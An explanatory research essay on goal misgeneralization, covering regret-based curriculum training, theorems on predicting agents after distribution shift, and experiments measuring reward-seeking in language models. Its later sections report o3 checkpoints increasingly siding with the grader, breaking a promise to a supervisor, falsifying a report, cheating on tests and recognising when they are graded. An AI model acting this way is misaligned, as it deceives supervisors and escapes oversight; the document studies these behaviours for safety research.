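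The edits in these runs could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the edits could instead put the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the training mixture contained none. But someone had to decide to let the edits move the cheese, and that decision already helps identify the proxy.

The thresholds generalize only to a limited extent, because the 1 per cent figure depends partly on how conspicuous the dish was. In the dish world, the researchers had encoded the dish six times in the agent's input and the cheese once, to make the dish more prominent. With a single copy of each, even randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Extra copies of the dish made randomization much more vulnerable but hardly affected the regret-based methods.

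The researchers also took one agent from each training set-up in the corner world and tested it with the cheese in each of 122 positions in a single maze. Agents trained with more advanced methods reached the cheese in more positions, but some agents still missed it in certain places. Average return hides such gaps, whereas Theorem 2 applies to every level. There are about 5 × 10⁵⁴ ways to place the walls, the mouse and the cheese in a level of this size, too many to check in any training run. Success on most levels therefore depends on whether the network generalizes from the levels it was trained on, which the theorem does not address.

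### Better searches

Newer work mostly tries to estimate regret better or to search more widely. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret can't be computed in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy, so it prefers levels that the agent solves some of the time. This may speed up learning, but it could work badly against a proxy goal. An agent that reliably runs to the corner almost never solves levels with the cheese elsewhere, so those levels would score low.

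*SPADE* (2026) uses a language model to design environments for an agent that reasons in text. The designer also writes a short hint for each environment, and its reward is an estimate of the agent's regret: the agent's return with the hint minus its return without it. This estimate could reveal a mistake that the agent always makes, which cannot be detected by comparing the agent with its own best past return, but only if the hint directs the agent towards the intended goal. Under idealized assumptions, at any equilibrium in which neither side randomizes, the agent performs optimally without hints in every valid environment. In practice, the estimated regret of some smaller models was negative because the hints misled them.

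Equilibrium results like this one are common in the field. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the standard version, in which the agent can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet certain conditions and the agent and the adversary reach a point where neither gains by changing its strategy alone. This result doesn't show that training reaches that point. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) proves convergence, but only to a policy that small adjustments can barely improve. For a neural network, such a policy may still be far from the minimax optimum that Theorem 2 assumes.

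Training can also stay at a poor policy for a long time before it improves. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found that agents in a gridworld moved in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. "Go to the corner" is a simpler rule than "find the cheese", so training may pause at that rule, although the study alone does not establish this.

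An adversary also changes the mixture of levels during training, so goals learned early might not persist. In Brown and Young's experiments, they did to some extent. However, a version of their predictive model that ignored the order of the training stages did nearly as well as the full one, so order seems to matter less than what the training contains.

### Where the labels went

Theorem 2 needs no labels or rewards at deployment, but it assumes that the training system can reach every level that might occur there and that the reward on those levels is correct. Training therefore supplies in advance the feedback that a transfer theorem requires on the new task, so Theorem 2 is not the zero-shot bound that representation transfer could not provide. Similarly, the picker can safely work alone in an orchard where fruit reddens early because a foreman has already corrected the picker under trees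 like those.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives a guarantee with the same structure for supervised learning. It bounds regret uniformly over many possible test distributions, each a reweighting of the training distribution. Reweighting can make a rare case common, but it cannot add a case that had no weight in training. The reward-transfer theorems of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do extrapolate to untried environments, but they require strong assumptions about the agent.

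Designers often train agents in a simulator because they cannot train them in the real environment. If every policy's return in a simulated level is within η of its return in the real one, a policy with a regret of at most ε in simulation has a regret of at most ε + 2η in reality. The error counts twice because the simulator can overestimate the return of the agent's policy and underestimate that of the best policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes to make η small by training the simulator against an agent that searches for the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong. This again requires data from the real environment, or at least from something that behaves like it.

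The reward assumption may be harder to meet. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations, and distinguishing levels are unusual by construction. An adversary could make such errors worse. Suppose a programming mistake rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese in a few rare levels. Random sampling would hardly ever select those levels, but a mouse that correctly goes to the cheese has a high measured regret there, so the adversary would replay them until the mouse learned to make an exception for them.

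Neither the adversary nor displaced coins can correct an agent that pursues only a high score, because such an agent has no regret in any correctly scored level. Its behaviour satisfies Theorem 2 as long as the levels come from the training set and are scored correctly.

One proposal is to let the adversary vary the reward as well. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests, as future work, finding the policy with the lowest worst-case regret across all plausible values of the correlation between the written reward and the true one. The main practical obstacle is estimating how often a policy visits each situation. The resulting policy would hedge between possible rewards, as the coin-tossing picker does, and its guarantee would hold only if the true reward were among the candidates.

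## What must be assumed about the agent itself?

Minimax-regret training works whatever goal the agent pursues, but its guarantee covers only levels that the training system can produce. Predictions about other environments depend on assumptions about the agent. The reward-transfer theorems assume that the agent has one objective, from a known class, and pursues it equally well everywhere. An agent with the right goal can still violate these assumptions. For example, a picker who wants only ripe apples will pick badly in an orchard where the grower sprays unripe fruit red, unless the picker knows about the spray.

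### A known goal and unknown beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) generously assumes that an observer knows the agent's utility, a number between 0 and 1 whose average the agent maximizes, and how often each decision leads to each result in the training environment. Something in the environment then changes, and the observer has to predict the agent's decision.

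Bellot and colleagues describe the agent with a world model, a set of cause-and-effect rules that the agent acts as if it followed. Its beliefs are the probabilities implied by these rules. They make no claim about what happens inside the agent. They justify the description with earlier results that a causal model can represent any agent that satisfies certain rationality axioms or can solve tasks in several environments.

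An agent is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the correct probabilities for the consequences of every decision there. Assuming that an agent is grounded amounts to assuming that training succeeded. Grounding doesn't determine what the agent expects after the environment changes, because different rules can produce the same probabilities in the original environment.

An observer can rule out a decision if every world model that fits the data makes some other decision better. The agent is weakly predictable in the changed environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Weak predictability is valuable if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

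### Two treatments

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease. In the training data, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. Among the other 60 per cent, each treatment works for a third.

The system then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. For the 40 per cent who would have had good blood pressure anyway, the drug changes nothing, so the observer knows the results. For the other 60 per cent, the observer has no data on how either treatment works once the drug has corrected their blood pressure.

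| Treatment | Known successes | Possible further successes | Success rate with the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other one had a positive advantage even in its worst case. Treatment 1's worst-case advantage over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and treatment 0's over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the observer can rule out neither. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both reproduce the training data exactly, and the system could be acting on either. With the second drug, treatment 1 succeeds more often in one model (0.8 against 0.2) and treatment 0 in the other (0.8 against 0.4).

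The 60 per cent may not respond like the 40 per cent even once their blood pressure is good, because a hidden factor, such as a patient's attitude to health, might affect both blood pressure and the response to treatment. If the observer could rule out such factors, the success rates of 100 and 50 per cent would apply to the 60 per cent too, and the system would be sure to choose treatment 1. Weaker restrictions on hidden factors also narrow the ranges.

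Theorem 1 generalizes the calculation to any intervention that fixes some variables at values z. If the agent makes one choice for all cases, the observer can rule out a decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

E[Y | z, d] · P_d(z) > E[Y | z, d*] · P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z).

Here Y is the utility and P_d(z) is how often the values z occur in training under decision d. The left side is the worst case for d and the right side is the best case for d*. Suppose z occurs with the same probability p under every decision. The left side is then at most p and the right side at least 1 − p, so the observer cannot rule anything out unless p is above one half. In the medical example p is 0.4, so even if treatment 1 had always worked for patients with good blood pressure and treatment 0 never had, the observer could not be sure of the system's choice.

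The condition becomes stricter if the agent sees information about each case before it decides, because the intervention might also change that information. Suppose z holds in 90 per cent of training cases. The observer can then predict the agent's choice in one kind of case only if that kind occurs together with z in more than 10 per cent of the training data, even if one decision has always succeeded there and the other has always failed. The observer therefore cannot predict what the agent will do in rarer cases, even when it can predict the common ones with certainty.

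The observer also has to know what the change is. Theorem 3 covers an agent that learns only that the causes of some variable will change, without learning how. The observer can then rule out nothing, whatever the training data. Partial information helps a little. If the system moves to a population where 90 per cent of patients are known to have the blood-pressure reading that 40 per cent had in training, the guaranteed gaps are −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. (These limits are not tight, so the true gaps may be somewhat better.)

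### Several training environments

Theorem 2 allows the agent to be grounded in several environments, where someone has already fixed some of the variables that will change. The observer calculates the best and worst case for each decision in each environment and keeps the narrowest limits, so adding an environment can narrow the limits but never widen them.

Suppose deployment will fix both blood pressure and sleep. If only 30 per cent of ordinary patients have good blood pressure and sleep well, the observer can't rule out either treatment from their data. Now add an environment in which a drug fixes blood pressure alone and 70 per cent of patients sleep well. Among those who sleep well, treatment 1 works for 90 per cent and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In deployment, treatment 1 then has a success rate of at least 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, even if it fails for all the other patients. Treatment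 0 has a success rate of at most 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.44, even if it works for all of them. The observer can therefore rule out treatment 0, although nobody has made both changes together.

If one of the training environments already contains the exact change, the upper and lower limits are equal, so the prediction is exact. One example is the coin game experiment that moves the coin at random in a few training levels. Those levels count as a separate environment, so it doesn't matter that they make up far less than half of training.

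The agent must be grounded in them, though. Bellot and colleagues consider approximate grounding, where the agent's probabilities may be slightly wrong. If the agent can misplace up to a tenth of the total probability, the guaranteed gaps in the medical example worsen from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. They estimated the last two figures by sampling; the exact minima are −0.6 and −0.9. If displaced coins make up 2 per cent of a single mixed training environment, an agent with that much error could be wrong about every one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues met the same difficulty when levels that distinguish between goals were rarer than the error that training tolerates.

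### A proxy utility

So far the observer has known what the agent maximizes. Bellot and colleagues also let the medical system maximize its own notion of health, Y*, instead of the marker of health Y that its designers measure. If nothing connects the two, the data rule out nothing. Suppose, however, that in training, whenever Y indicates health, Y* agrees with a probability of at least α. With α = 0.9, the guaranteed gaps are

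0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 for treatment 1 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for treatment 0.

The assumption concerns only the training environment. The limits hold for any relation between Y and Y* after the change, so this result is the closest Bellot and colleagues come to a bound on goal misgeneralization.

A formula of this form can never be positive, because neither α nor a success rate can exceed 1, so it cannot rule out a decision. It uses only the proxy's agreement about successes. If the proxy also agrees about failures with a probability of at least α, the same reasoning gives

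advantage of treatment 1 ≥ α · [P₁(success, z) + P₀(failure, z)] − 1.

In the example this is −0.46, which is still too low. But if z held in 95 per cent of training cases, and treatment 1 always worked there while treatment 0 never did, the value would be 0.9 × 1.9 − 1 = 0.71. The observer could then be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0, without knowing what its proxy was.

A bound exists for an agent with an unknown proxy, but it is useful only if the new situation is common in training. In the original coin game, the coin and the wall always coincide and α is 1, but the coin is never in the middle of a level. This makes p = 0 and the bound −1, which every agent satisfies.

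### What competence at many goals reveals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can read an agent's world model from its behaviour if the agent is competent at enough goals. The agent receives each goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the shed, then the ladder", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The proof also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, fixed rules and nothing hidden from the agent, and that every state can be reached from every other.

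Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, we could offer a picker two ways to succeed over the next 50 drops: at most k crates break, or more than k do. The picker has to commit to one with its first action. Repeating this for different values of k shows where the picker switches, and therefore how often it expects crates to break.

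When a transition has a probability of 0.5, with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error bound is about 0.02, twice the probability, so a competent agent may have learned nothing about rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. In experiments, however, their method recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of the assumed competence.

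Here a diverse set of goals does yield a guarantee, but only about what the agent knows. The goals are given to the agent, and the theorem does not cover what it does if it receives no goal or misinterprets the one it receives. Two agents with identical world models can carry opposite objectives into a new task. The world model also describes the environment where the agent has proved competent, and the next environment may work differently.

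Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older ones. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find the goal. Their own method uses a policy and a goal to find the world model. Anyone worried about goal misgeneralization knows the agent's policy in training but can't be sure of its goal or its world model. A picker who takes unripe red apples may want red fruit or may wrongly believe that red fruit is always ripe. Telling the picker that red fruit can be unripe would help only in the second case.

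### An objective that fits every correct grade

Even if the agent's beliefs are accurate and it has only one objective, that objective may be a high score rather than the intended goal. The designer cannot distinguish the two using correctly scored environments, no matter how often they move the coin.

The grader is the automated process that scores behaviour in training. Suppose it is wrong in a share q of the environments, and that in those environments an agent that does what the designer wanted loses L reward on average. An equally skilled agent that pursues whatever the grader rewards then earns qL more reward on average across all environments. Training therefore favours the second agent unless q is zero, in which case it treats the two alike. Adding correctly graded environments shrinks the second agent's advantage but never reverses it.

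Correcting individual cases does not solve the problem either. If a designer finds an environment where the agent did what the grader rewarded at the users' expense, and changes the grader to penalize this, the agent can learn what the grader now rewards there.

Langosco and colleagues could expose the wall-seeking agent by moving the coin. The equivalent test for reward-seeking is to change what the agent believes about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models, and calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. An agent that collects coins whatever it believes about the grader is not reward-seeking in this sense, even if it scores well.

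They changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described a world where the grader rewards one particular thing. Telling a model this in its prompt might have failed, because the model could have disbelieved the claim or recognized a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so the models could not just imitate a described behaviour.

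Early trials showed that changing only a model's belief about the grader was not enough, because a model that learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style might infer that users want it too, and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught models that the grader and another authority, such as users, have conflicting preferences. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies' behavior shows whose preferences the model follows.

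They used three coding-style choices with no right answer and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. To check the method, they trained three models to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively, and tested whether it could identify each model's target. It usually could, except for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this result to the model rather than the method, for several reasons, including that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that this model had learned its target least well.

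### Following the grader in o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons before it answers, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. For each version they trained 36 copies, one for every combination of style, pair of authorities and direction. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to any authority. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, for reasons the researchers do not know.

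In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish the job. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
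| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the same version had before it read the documents, perhaps because the documents made honesty more prominent. Comparing the copies with each other accounts for this effect. The early and late versions differed in the same way on a second task, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed.

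Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader without anyone intending it. The tested versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one authority.

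### Does varied training favour the score?

*Physics of RL* proposed that diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Several papers from late 2026 offer ways to examine the mechanism by studying what makes a trait, meaning any measurable property of a model's outputs, more common. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. A trait that occurs more often in those answers than in the others becomes more common, even if the reward isn't based on it.

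*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a small policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. Some actions also had an irrelevant trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, as predicted by the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. A trait that no action displayed could not change in frequency.

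A trait's starting frequency therefore matters as well as its advantage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning predicts its later alignment-relevant behaviour, but that reinforcement learning can change the frequencies of traits dramatically. Combining a trait's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward function gave better predictions. A related equation for the growth of reward, fitted to a single run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

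A December 2026 Apollo Research paper by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such training pressures. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training can add a total of 10 units to the logarithm of a strategy's weight, divided equally among K kinds of environment. A trick that works in only one kind gains 10/K there. A general strategy gains the full 10 everywhere, if what the agent learns in one kind of environment carries over to the others. If the general strategy starts 7 units behind the trick, which makes it about 1,100 times rarer, it is 2 units behind after training on two kinds of environment. With four kinds, and no extra computation,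 it finishes half a unit ahead.

The result depends on how well learning carries over from one environment to others. If only a tenth of each gain reached the other environments, the general strategy could never make up more than one unit of its deficit. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, one reader similarly concludes that reward-seeking has an edge if it transfers more easily than local skills are learned. In another exchange, commenters note that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably works across environments too.

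Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, so varied training would favour it over local tricks just as much as it would favour reward-seeking. In the simplified model, the relative frequency of the two strategies stays as it was before reinforcement learning if the grading is always correct, and shifts towards reward-seeking if the grading contains errors. The calculation therefore supports the prediction about general strategies, but diversity alone does not determine which one an agent adopts. The increase in o3 suggests that something in its training favoured attention to the grader, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

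Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that all lead to the highest possible reward in training, and says there is no special reason to expect it over the others. It adds that certain training techniques may help aligned motivations earn nearly as much reward. One such technique, inoculation prompting, uses training prompts that permit exploiting the grader, so that doing so no longer conflicts with the model's instructions.

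### Would such an agent behave badly?

A reward-seeking agent behaves as intended wherever it expects a grader whose standards match the designer's. It may be easier to direct than an agent with a fixed proxy. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 per cent of the time once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An agent that always runs to the wall would keep running there even after learning that the coin gives the reward.

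Suppose that the agent's regret is at most ε in situations where it expects to be graded correctly, that these situations make up a share s of deployment, and that regret never exceeds 1. Its average regret in deployment is then at most sε + (1 − s). When ε = 0.01 and s = 0.99, this bound is about 0.02.

The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of s, which depends on what the agent believes in deployment. Højmark and colleagues argue that problems are most likely where oversight is missing or faulty. If there is no grader, the agent's objective no longer determines what it should do. They also distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Only the first has a reason to keep pleasing a grader that can no longer affect it. Their test does not distinguish the two, because both models' behavior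 depends on their beliefs about the grader.

These beliefs may also be wrong. According to an OpenAI post, a model can correctly recognize a safety test that requires it to refuse dangerous instructions and still conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction. Late in o3's training, the researchers sometimes struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

### Is there one objective to carry over?

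Many researchers doubt that trained models have a single, stable objective, and some experiments on simpler agents support this doubt. The coin agent's actor and critic favoured different goals, and the agents Brown and Young trained remained partly attracted to an earlier goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain kind of input. In conversation, the same model might rely on a sense of what users like, while it might reason about graders when it writes code.

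Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly resembles the pursuit of good scores. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), a short forum post, suggests that models follow automated graders to the letter but may pay more attention to intentions when a person is judging. If so, removing what a model knows about graders could backfire, because the model might start taking people's instructions just as literally. Puria presents this as only one possible scenario.

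Assuming that an agent has a single objective rules out no policy unless the theorem also limits the class of possible rewards. Every policy is optimal for a reward that is 1 for the actions the policy takes and 0 for all others. Even an agent that switches goals between conversation and coding maximizes a single reward, if that reward may depend on the setting. A theorem could limit the class to, for example, weighted sums of known features with the same weights in every setting.

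That limit lets training in a few environments constrain behaviour in others, but the possibility of reward-seeking makes the limit hard to justify. Suppose we enlarge the class by adding features that count only when the agent is being graded. The ratio κ, which compares errors in deployment with errors in training, is finite only if training varies every combination of features that deployment varies. Only graded episodes produce reward, so training never penalizes a change that affects only ungraded behaviour, and κ is infinite.

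A designer can try to hide the grading, because an agent that can't tell graded episodes from ungraded ones has to behave the same way in both. This removes the features that distinguish them from the class. Hiding the grading gets harder as models get better at noticing cues. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding about its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

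The alternative is to measure ungraded behaviour without training on it, as the experiments with invented documents do. This can show that an agent's objective depends on the grader, and it can provide an estimate of the agent's regret on the tested tasks. Extending that estimate to other tasks again requires an assumption about how the agent's objective varies between tasks.
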